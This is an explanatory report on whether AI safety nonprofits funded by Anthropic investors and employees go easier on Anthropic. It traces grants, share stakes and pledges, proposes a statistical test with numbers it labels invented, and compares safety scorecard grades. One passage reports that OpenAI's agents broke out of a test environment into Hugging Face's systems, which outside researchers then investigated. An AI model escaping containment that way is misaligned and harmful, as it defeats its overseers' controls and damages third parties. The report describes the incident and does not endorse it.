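# Do AI safety groups funded by Anthropic's backers go easier on Anthropic?

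## The accusation and the money behind it

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and approach to safety, and they built Anthropic's reputation on caution. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

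Nonprofit groups outside Anthropic and its rivals work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. They test models, grade companies on their safety practices, lobby for bills and publicly criticize companies. Most depend on grants. Several of the largest donors hold or have held shares in Anthropic, and some have family there. In this report, a lab-linked funder is a donor or grantmaker with money or leadership tied to an AI company, and a grantee is an organization that receives money from one.

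The strongest form of the accusation is that the people who pay for independent scrutiny of AI companies have a stake in Anthropic. Their wealth, or the wealth of their charities, grows when Anthropic does well, and they also choose which groups get to exist. The groups know where the money comes from and expect a great deal more of it. So, the accusation goes, even without being told to, they find fewer faults in Anthropic than in OpenAI, Google or xAI when the companies behave alike, or they state the faults more gently, or they ask for less.

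### Who makes the charge

People who agree on little else make some version of this accusation. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest grantmaker (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The quotation comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which also cites a forum user's prediction that donors from the AI industry will not "bite the hand that feeds them". Elmore applied for funding and did not get it, so she has a grievance of her own. Her complaint is also narrower than the full accusation, because it concerns which groups a funder picks. A funder could pick only mild critics without any grantee softening its criticism. Transformer disclosed alongside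 the charge that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic within the AI safety community, has argued on its forums that the community was wrong to back Anthropic in 2021. In his view, sympathetic billionaires and well-known researchers helped launch a company that then competed on capabilities and lobbied for weak rules. His criticism is mainly of Anthropic and the people who vouched for it, and only indirectly of the groups those people fund.

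A right-leaning version of the accusation spread in September 2026. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, published a long post on X tracing money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, to METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, and to a center that funds journalism about AI. Bass called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had drawn nearly 5 million views, and said Protos had not checked whether it was true. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) made a similar case that week, but it relied on friendships, marriages and university circles and hardly mentioned money.

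Since November 2026, the critics have included Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The day before Anthropic's listing, the center published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", with Nobel laureates among the signatories. According to Mint, the statement concerns Anthropic's actions, including its removal of a commitment to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell short.

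Some critics make arguments that don't depend on anyone's motives. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, a forum essay of March 2026, describes a loop in which effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good per dollar, sends talented people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and they give to the groups that evaluate the companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack essay that summarizes this argument, adds that groups whose conclusions would constrain the industry end up at a disadvantage without anyone having to arrange it. (Its numbers need care, since it puts Coefficient Giving's total giving across all causes at $336 million, about a twentieth of the real figure.) TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if the budgets for auditing AI companies come from AI shares, they shrink when the shares fall,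 which may be just when the audits matter most.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, made a different charge, which people often confuse with this one. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The charge is that Anthropic frightens the public and lawmakers into adopting rules that its competitors will find harder to bear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, rejected this and judged that Clark and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe what they say about the danger.

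Sacks claims that safety advocates make too much noise about AI, while the accusation about funders is that advocates say too little about Anthropic. These could both be true, since a group might be loud about AI in general and quiet about one company, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, moves from one to the other within a single column.

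Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, does the same. Its subject is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with human lives. The newsletter points out that at least two of the first three people to repost him with a comment came from groups that receive money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking process that runs largely on the wealth of the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. At most, this shows an advocacy network at work. It fits poorly with the claim that such groups protect Anthropic, because they were spreading an attack on the company.

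### Moskovitz's shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. His wife, Cari Tuna, who leads their philanthropy, says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that this was before anyone could tell that AI labs would make money. In early 2025, well before Bass wrote about the problem, the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they did this so that any large return could go back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

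Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. Moskovitz was then worth about $11 billion, and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, had roughly another $10 billion. The Anthropic shares were therefore 2 or 3 percent of what the couple could give away, which gave them little financial reason to try to influence a whole field.

Anthropic's rising valuation has made the donated holding worth much more than the $500 million Forbes earlier estimated. Forbes later put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company, according to Protos. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and about $12 billion at the listing, which is more than Good Ventures' entire endowment a year earlier. But the actual stake may be smaller. If Forbes based its earlier estimate on the September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, $500 million was a little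 under 0.3% of the company. That share would be worth around $4 billion at the listing, before subtracting any dilution from later share issues. A reasonable range is therefore a few billion dollars to about $12 billion, and even the low end is a large sum for a field this small.

People disagree about where the shares are held, though less than the argument online suggests. Moskovitz has said that they are "entirely in our foundation" and that he gets no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has written that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. Forbes did not name the vehicle. Protos did not find Anthropic by name in Good Ventures' latest available tax filing, which shows $10.1 billion in assets, but the filing lumps private investments into generic categories, so it doesn't show whether Good Ventures holds the shares.

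These statements can all be true. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are legally separate. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and Forbes India reports that Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, recommends almost all of the couple's grants. If "our foundation" means Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving has never owned an Anthropic share, but proceeds from the shares could still pay for grants it recommends. Bass's critics are right about ownership, though his argument linking the shares to the grants would still hold with Good Ventures named as the owner. No public document yet shows that Anthropic shares paid for a grant.

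Moskovitz presumably can no longer spend the money on himself, but he and Tuna still decide where it goes. A foundation that grows with Anthropic can do more of what they want, and that may be the benefit they care about, since they have said they intend to give away nearly everything. This incentive is weaker than private profit, but it also gives them a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

Most of the couple's money comes from Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI models. If safety groups go easier on the companies that made their funders rich, they should go somewhat easier on Meta too.

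### Tallinn, FTX and Karnofsky

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who helped found Skype, led the round in which Moskovitz took part. The round valued Anthropic at $623 million, according to *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), a report in the Estonian business daily Äripäev. At that valuation, the investors together got roughly a fifth of the company, but Tallinn's part of that fifth is not public. He told Äripäev's technology site that several later rounds had considerably diluted the stake held by Metaplanet, his investment company. He had earlier called Anthropic his most prominent investment in AI.

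Tallinn has publicly defended his approach, which is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders can easily raise money, so Anthropic would have existed without him on ordinary venture capital, while his own giving rises and falls with his net worth. He grants that critics have a fair point when they ask why someone worried about AI invests in it, and says he had reservations at the time about the approval his money signalled. This defence addresses whether he sped Anthropic up, but not the conflict of interest. In one respect it strengthens that concern, because if his giving follows his wealth, and Anthropic is a large part of his wealth, then his grantees do better when Anthropic does.

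A third early backer from the same circles no longer holds a stake. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing. The stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the money went towards repaying FTX's customers.

That figure comes from *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), which is mainly about Holden Karnofsky, the tie that critics cite most. Karnofsky founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's own rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. He then led the rewrite of the policy published in February 2026.

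Karnofsky has a large financial interest in Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, reports that his wife, Daniela Amodei, held about 241 million shares before the listing, counting his options and stock units. At the offering price of $83, the couple's holding was worth about $20 billion.

Berger has been chief executive of Coefficient Giving since 2023, more than a year before Karnofsky went to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is hostile to the arrangement, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced a grant, but complains that no mechanism exists to prevent this. That seems about right. His remaining ties to the organization are friendship, shared ideas and people he once hired. Influence of that kind is hard to document and equally hard to rule out, and his marriage doesn't show whether it occurs.

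### The money still to come

The sums above are small beside what Anthropic's seven founders promised early in 2026, when they all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In February, with the company valued at $380 billion, Transformer calculated that the pledge would come to $37.8 billion. By the end of May it had risen to nearly $93 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic's $965B valuation creates 7 new AI billionaires worth $16.6B each*. At the offering price it was $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The prospectus figures are consistent with this, since seven holdings of about 240 million shares each, at $83 a share, are worth about $140 billion, and 80% of that is $112 billion. Coefficient Giving, by comparison, has directed about $7 billion since 2014.

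Employees have also made pledges, which TechCrunch estimated at about $23 billion and to which Anthropic may add some $53 billion in matching shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The company matches long-serving employees three to one and newer ones one to one. The totals depend on the share price and on people fulfilling their pledges.

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of this money will go to AI safety groups and to organizations close to effective altruism. As a rough indicator, Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. Causes such as global health and animal welfare will compete for the same gifts, and no one knows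 yet how the money will be divided.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky acknowledged in a forum post about the policy that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. Nonprofits that accept such donations may not meet the policy's standard of independence.

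Giving shares away does not always end the donor's connection with the company. Dario Amodei holds proxies to vote about 4.6 million Anthropic shares held in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend the grants. Employees get a special class of share that carries votes on certain matters but no claim on profits. The blogger thezvi finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that these votes depend almost entirely on how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. A charity that keeps donated stock also has its own reason to want the share price to hold up.

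Anthropic is also setting up a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion at the price TechCrunch used. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, with none of a foundation's payout and disclosure duties, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and to keep the fund's equity out of lobbying and political giving. Anthropic would be directly funding any safety group that took a grant from the fund. "Nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is," Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told the newspaper.

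Very little of this money had reached anyone by the time of the listing. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. A nonprofit that hopes for a gift in 2027 still has some reason to be tactful in 2026. But the prospect of employees' donations is a poor explanation for anything a group said about Anthropic in 2023, when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value.

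### "Not the Anthropic Foundation"

In the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He added that he did not think his organization had the same personal stakes in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI as the other players.

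This is a good answer about the past, but a weaker one about the future. Nearly all of the $7 billion came from a Facebook fortune, and the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health. But Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI wealth. Since changing its name, it has openly courted outside donors. Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come, because Anthropic's donors are a bunch of individuals. Coefficient Giving doesn't belong to Anthropic, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with a few thousand people who work there.

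The same funders have also had ties to OpenAI. In 2017 Good Ventures gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d'Asana est optimiste sur l'IA mais préoccupé par les risques* recounts that the grant was meant to secure a role in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021, which made this tie closer in one way than the later one to Anthropic, since public accounts mention no comparable seat that came with Moskovitz's investment. But the OpenAI money was a gift, and neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of the company. OpenAI's rise has therefore earned them nothing, while Anthropic's may have earned their charities billions. If money influences these funders at all, it should now incline them towards Anthropic.

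But OpenAI has its own philanthropic arm, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. It has hired one of Berger's senior colleagues, exchanges information with Coefficient Giving, and wants to fund some of the same work on AI risks. A safety group looking for its next grant therefore has two very large potential sources of money, one tied to each company, and as much reason to be polite to OpenAI as to Anthropic.

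## Turning the accusation into a test

The accusation contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that grantees criticize Anthropic less than they criticize other AI companies, that they do so even when the companies behave alike, and that the funding causes the difference.

Counting criticisms can show whether grantees criticize Anthropic less than other companies. Checking whether they do so for comparable conduct also requires judging what the companies did, which is harder. Grantees may criticize Anthropic less because it has done less wrong. Equal criticism could still be lenient toward Anthropic, for example if it broke a promise that OpenAI kept and grantees wrote equally harsh things about both companies that month.

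If grantees are gentler on Anthropic than other groups are, money could be the reason, but so could shared beliefs or old friendships. To test whether money is the cause, it would help to know how a group's criticism changes when a grant starts or stops, whether groups that depend on lab-linked money are gentler than groups that get a little of it, and what staff say about criticism they held back.

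The critics mostly haven't counted how often these groups criticize Anthropic. Bass (2026) reasons that METR "cannot afford to disrupt that growth" in Anthropic's shares, and concludes that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". Bass infers bias from funding without comparing what METR published about Anthropic with what it published about anyone else. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also traces money without counting critiques, because it considers the arrangement objectionable whatever the grantees write. It argues that if a drug company's early investor funded the institute that evaluates the drug, disclosure rules would apply however critical the evaluations were. That is a fair argument for disclosure, and perhaps for keeping some groups out of official roles, but it isn't evidence that anyone has gone easier on Anthropic.

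### Why a simple count misleads

OpenAI has more users and more products than Anthropic, so more can go wrong and more people want to read about OpenAI. An unbiased safety group could easily write twice as much about OpenAI as about Anthropic.

The companies' conduct differs too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that works on keeping AI systems under control. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their joint investigation would add to any tally of scrutiny of OpenAI even if Moskovitz had never bought an Anthropic share, because it happened as a result of the incident and OpenAI's decision to let them in.

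Disclosure can raise or lower the number of criticisms a company receives. A company that publishes long accounts of its own safety tests gives critics more to criticize, while a secretive one may get a single complaint about secrecy. A company that makes detailed promises can also be criticized for breaking them. Critics have been able to hold Anthropic to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a rival with no such policy would undeservedly avoid that criticism.

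One way to address these problems is to compare grantees with unlinked groups' treatment of the same companies over the same period. If Anthropic draws less criticism because it behaves better than OpenAI, or because it is smaller, unlinked groups should also publish fewer critiques of it. The test is therefore whether, and by how much, grantees direct a smaller share of their criticism at Anthropic than unlinked groups do.

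OpenAI is a reasonable rival to compare with Anthropic, since Moskovitz and Tuna own none of it. Comparing Anthropic with Meta would work poorly, because the couple's Facebook money could make grantees go easy on both companies and so appear even-handed.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose someone collects a year of critiques and sorts them by who wrote them and which company they concern.

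| | Critiques of Anthropic | Critiques of OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 12 | 28 | 0.43 |
| Unlinked groups | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

The grantees' row on its own looks bad, with fewer than half as many critiques of Anthropic as of OpenAI. But the unlinked groups, who have no such money to protect, published only half as many themselves. Dividing one ratio by the other gives

(12 ÷ 28) ÷ (10 ÷ 20) = 0.86.

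If the grantees had divided their criticism between the two companies in the same ratio as the unlinked groups, they would have published 14 critiques of Anthropic alongside their 28 of OpenAI. They published 12, so the whole apparent asymmetry is a difference of two critiques.

Two critiques could easily be chance, and a 95% interval shows how easily. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. For a ratio of ratios the usual method works with natural logarithms, because on that scale halving and doubling are equally far from no difference. The logarithm of 0.86 is about −0.154. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is the square root of the sum of one over each count:

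√(1/12 + 1/28 + 1/10 + 1/20) = √0.269 = 0.519.

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.154 gives a range from −1.171 to 0.862, or about 0.31 to 2.4 when converted back from logarithms. The counts are compatible with grantees publishing less than a third of the expected criticism of Anthropic or more than twice the expected amount, so they don't show whether grantees go easier on the company.

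With so few critiques, only a very lopsided record would show a clear difference. If the other three counts stayed the same, the grantees could publish no more than 3 critiques of Anthropic, against 28 of OpenAI, for the interval to exclude 1, the value that means no difference. If the true ratio were 0.86, a modest gap, detecting it would take about 44 times as many critiques in every cell, or more than 3,000 in all instead of 70, and a handful of nonprofits may never write that many.

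Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula treats every critique as an independent event. A single incident can set off a dozen posts, and several groups often sign one letter. A count of 12 may reflect only four or five separate decisions to criticize.

### When differences in conduct cancel out

The method rests on an assumption that a little algebra brings out. Let *g* be how much grantees write in general and *u* how much unlinked groups write. Let *A* be how much Anthropic gives critics to write about, through its faults, size and disclosures, and let *O* be the same for OpenAI. Let *L* be any leniency that grantees show towards Anthropic, so that *L* = 1 means none and *L* = 0.5 means they publish half of what they otherwise would. On average, then, grantees publish *gAL* critiques of Anthropic and *gO* of OpenAI, while unlinked groups publish *uA* and *uO*. The ratio of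 ratios is

(*gAL* ÷ *gO*) ÷ (*uA* ÷ *uO*) = *L*.

Only the leniency affects the answer. The answer stays the same if OpenAI behaves three times as badly as Anthropic or has ten times the users, or if some groups write more than others.

This only works if *A* and *O* mean the same thing to both sets of groups, and often they won't. Suppose that in the invented year Anthropic committed 3 faults in its safety policy and OpenAI committed 7, while Anthropic had 5 copyright disputes and OpenAI had 10. Grantees care only about safety policy and write 4 critiques per fault. Unlinked groups care only about copyright and write 2 per dispute. The grantees then publish 12 critiques of Anthropic and 28 of OpenAI, and the unlinked groups publish 10 and 20, as in the table. The ratio of ratios is again 0.86, but it reflects the different conduct each set of groups judged rather than any leniency.

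The same thing happens if grantees have inside information about one company, or if the two counts cover different months. Unlinked groups may also be biased. A group that regards talk of AI catastrophe as marketing may be especially hard on Anthropic, which talks about it most, and a fair grantee would look lenient by comparison.

The partial remedy is to compare only how both sets of groups respond to the same thing, such as a single broken commitment or a single bill. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves fewer critiques to count, which widens the interval.

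Counting critiques also doesn't measure how severe they are or what the critics demand. A grantee could publish its full share of critiques of Anthropic but describe every fault mildly, as "disappointing". To test for this, researchers could remove the companies' names, have readers score each text for severity, and compare the averages in the same way. They should decide what counts as a critique and which groups count as grantees before looking at any totals.

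### Who takes whose money

Sorting the groups is harder than the arithmetic. The best public record is for Tallinn's giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists most of that year's recommended grants, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) does the same for the year before. The fund said it planned to publish its 2026 recommendations in the autumn of 2026 and expected them to total $20 million to $40 million.

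Tallinn shares the choice of these grants with a dozen recommenders, who work in three tracks and estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. He sets how much to defer to each recommender, software uses those settings and the estimates to calculate grant amounts, and in 2025 he could make final adjustments. The process favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, even if others aren't. That should make it easier for an abrasive critic to get money than it would be under a committee that needs consensus, though Tallinn's own preferences still affect both the deference settings and any final adjustments.

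The table shows the latest lab-linked money on record for ten groups that often come up in arguments about Anthropic. SFF is the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Group | Lab-linked funder, amount and year | Share of budget, where known | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving, $36,566,000 (2025) | Probably most; over 12 times its 2024 spending | Grantee |
| Transformer and its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Coefficient Giving; SFF, up to $783,000 to Tarbell (2025) | Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder | Grantee |
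| SaferAI | SFF, up to $311,000 (2025) | Tallinn is the main funder, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | Grantee |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | SFF, $433,911, plus $772,000 to its Action Fund (2025); Open Philanthropy, $1,866,559 (2023) | Open Philanthropy gave nearly half of operating revenue in 2022–23 | Grantee of Tallinn; past grantee of Coefficient Giving |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | SFF, up to $1,607,000 (2025) | – | Grantee |
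| Encode | SFF, $516,000 (2025) | – | Grantee |
| METR | SFF, up to $548,000 (2025) | Under 1% of its recent funding commitments | Grantee of Tallinn; unclear for Coefficient Giving |
| The Midas Project | SFF, $31,000 (2024) | Large beside its early budget | Past grantee |
| Future of Life Institute | None in the SFF lists for 2024 and 2025 | – | Unclear; Tallinn co-founded it |
| AI Now Institute | None in the SFF lists for 2024 and 2025 | – | Unclear; possibly unlinked |

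"Up to" marks grants that include a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if the group raises money elsewhere. MIRI, which wants governments to halt the race to more powerful AI, was granted up to $1,607,000, but only $215,000 of that came without this condition. Tallinn would pay the other $1,392,000 only to match, dollar for dollar, what other donors gave by the end of 2025. One stated aim of the pledges is to make grantees more independent. A group that collects a full dollar-for-dollar match has raised at least as much new money from other people as it gets from Tallinn's pledge.

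Redwood is the clearest case of dependence. Its grant of about $36.6 million, for work on controlling AI systems and on models that fake good behavior, is far larger than anything else in the table. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* had already counted roughly $25 million for Redwood in Coefficient Giving's grants database, beginning with $9,420,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2021. It also found in Redwood's tax filings that revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while Redwood spent $2.9 million. Large grants tend to arrive in one year and last for several, so spending measures dependence better than revenue does. One funder has given Redwood enough to cover a decade of spending at its old size.

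CAIS is harder to classify because it is a former grantee of Open Philanthropy, the funder that critics talk about most, and a recent grantee of Tallinn. Open Philanthropy recommended $4,025,729 for CAIS in 2023 and followed it later that year with what Open Philanthropy (2023) called an "exit grant", meant to cover about one more year of operations. Tallinn continued to fund CAIS. His recommenders settled on $289,000 for 2025, but the fund had already awarded CAIS $433,911 in advance, and under its rules the larger sum stands.

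Classifying a group like CAIS as a grantee or as unlinked can change the result. In the invented example, such a group might have written 4 of the grantees' critiques of Anthropic and 4 of their critiques of OpenAI. If the person counting moves it to the unlinked side because its big grant ended years ago, the grantees have 8 critiques of Anthropic and 24 of OpenAI, and the unlinked groups have 14 and 24. The ratio of ratios drops from 0.86 to 0.57. The interval still includes 1, but the two ratios could lead to very different newspaper headlines.

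Bass attacks METR hardest, but on the known figures it is among the groups least dependent on lab-linked money. METR lists many supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. It says it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. Tallinn's $548,000 is less than 1 percent of the $71 million in new commitments that METR announced over six months of 2026, according to Protos.

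It's unclear how much, if anything, METR receives from Coefficient Giving. METR's list doesn't name it, but the list is incomplete. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Protos' *Amazon's $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* states that METR now receives money from both Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, but doesn't give an amount. METR also receives money from funds that pool many donors' contributions, such as one run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. A small indirect contribution is plausible, but the overwhelming dependence that Bass describes would require a grant that nobody has yet identified.

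The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' broken promises, says on its fundraising page, *The Midas Project*, that it refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. The rule doesn't mention investors, so it allows Tallinn's $31,000. That was a significant sum for the group at the time. It had run its first campaigns on less than $25,000, according to Manifund's *The Midas Project*, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, once put its reserves at about $50,000 plus pending grants, enough for about a year. Tallinn's recommended grant to Encode, which lobbies for AI laws, rose from $50,000 in 2024 to $516,000 in 2025.

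Tarbell, which pays for journalists to cover AI and publishes Transformer, has an unusually wide range of donors. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and several private individuals. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that it keeps "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". That commitment covers who edits the stories, but it doesn't settle the more relevant question of whether reporters think about the next grant.

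### A shortage of unlinked groups

Eight of the ten groups have taken money from Moskovitz and Tuna, from Tallinn, or from both. That leaves two candidates for the unlinked side, and neither is ideal.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superhuman AI and needs little grant money. Much of its wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, an aggregator and a weak source, puts the gift at $665 million. The institute looks unlinked to the labs by income, but Tallinn helped found it, and it could count as a lab-linked funder itself because of who leads it. It has given money to Tarbell.

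AI Now, a New York institute, studies the power of technology companies and AI's effects on workers. It may well receive no lab-linked money, but its concerns are very different from those of Redwood or MIRI, so differences in conduct would not cancel out if it were the comparison group.

These groups alone therefore can't provide the clean comparison in the worked example. University researchers, newspapers and government testers can stand in for some of the missing unlinked groups, if they are judging the same conduct. The comparison can also use how much each group depends on money from Anthropic's backers, rather than just whether it is linked to them. If money softens criticism, Redwood should be gentler on Anthropic than METR is, and METR gentler than AI Now, after accounting for differences in their work.

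Another test is to compare how each group treated Anthropic before and after its funding changed. CAIS lost Open Philanthropy's support after an exit grant in 2023, and Redwood had almost no new revenue in 2024 before its largest grant arrived. If the funding kept either group quiet about Anthropic, that group should have spoken more freely when the funding lapsed. But a group between grants may still hold back in the hope of getting another.

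## Comparing the grades Anthropic gets on safety scorecards

Scorecards rate several AI companies against the same safety criteria, including companies that have had a quiet year, so they avoid one problem with counting critiques. Some scorecards come from groups with ties to Anthropic's backers, and others come from people with weaker ties or none. If the ties make raters lenient toward Anthropic, it should lead its rivals by more on the linked groups' scorecards.

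Two of the main scorecards come from groups linked to Tallinn. SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, depends mainly on his money. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, has a looser tie to him.

### How the linked groups grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff chose 37 indicators across these domains, gathered public evidence on each company, and sent each one 35 questions about things companies seldom disclose, such as their whistleblowing rules. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

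The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't work out why Anthropic got a B for governance when OpenAI got a C. Companies can add evidence by answering the survey, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did in 2026, but the institute doesn't describe any stage at which they can dispute a grade.

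The institute says it picked panelists for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". Most are professors, but Sneha Revanur runs Encode, one of Tallinn's grantees. Not every panelist grades every domain, so her grades could count for more than a seventh of some averages.

SaferAI gives its graders less discretion. For its December 2025 ratings, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They graded only each company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

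SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and his colleagues had earlier adapted the underlying standards from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, and vague language such as "we may consider" earns less than a firm commitment. The criteria are grouped into four dimensions that count equally: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. Within each dimension, the researchers weight the criteria by how important they think each one is. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

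They don't describe asking the companies for comments. But they published their reasoning, with quotations, for all 780 pairs of company and criterion, so a rival that suspects favoritism can check for it.

### Anthropic's grades since 2024

The table gives the overall grades in each edition, newest first for each rater. A dash means the grade is unavailable.

| Rater and edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
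|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.10) | D (1.17) |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | C+ | Second place | Below OpenAI | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower | F | D+ or lower |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
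| SaferAI, July 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% | 22% | 18% |

Anthropic came first every time. The December 2025 figures come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The July edition, also titled *AI Safety Index* (2025), credited Anthropic with the only trials with human participants to test whether a model helps people with dangerous biology. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

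Anthropic has ranked first but still drawn criticism. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for their plans to control future, more powerful systems. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the previous edition's reviewers had found it "kind of jarring" that companies were pursuing superhuman AI without a plan to manage it safely. The 2026 panel also criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements".

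Anthropic's 2026 grade for its safety framework looks odd. It rose from C+ to B−, while OpenAI's stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. Yet Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers faulted all three companies, along with Meta, for weakening their commitments to pause development. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse its February change.

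That could be leniency, but Meta's grade in the same domain also rose, from D+ to C−, and the institute praises Anthropic's new policy for its detail and its commitments to outside audits. Without the individual grades, nobody outside the panel can tell how the reviewers weighed these strengths against the lost commitment.

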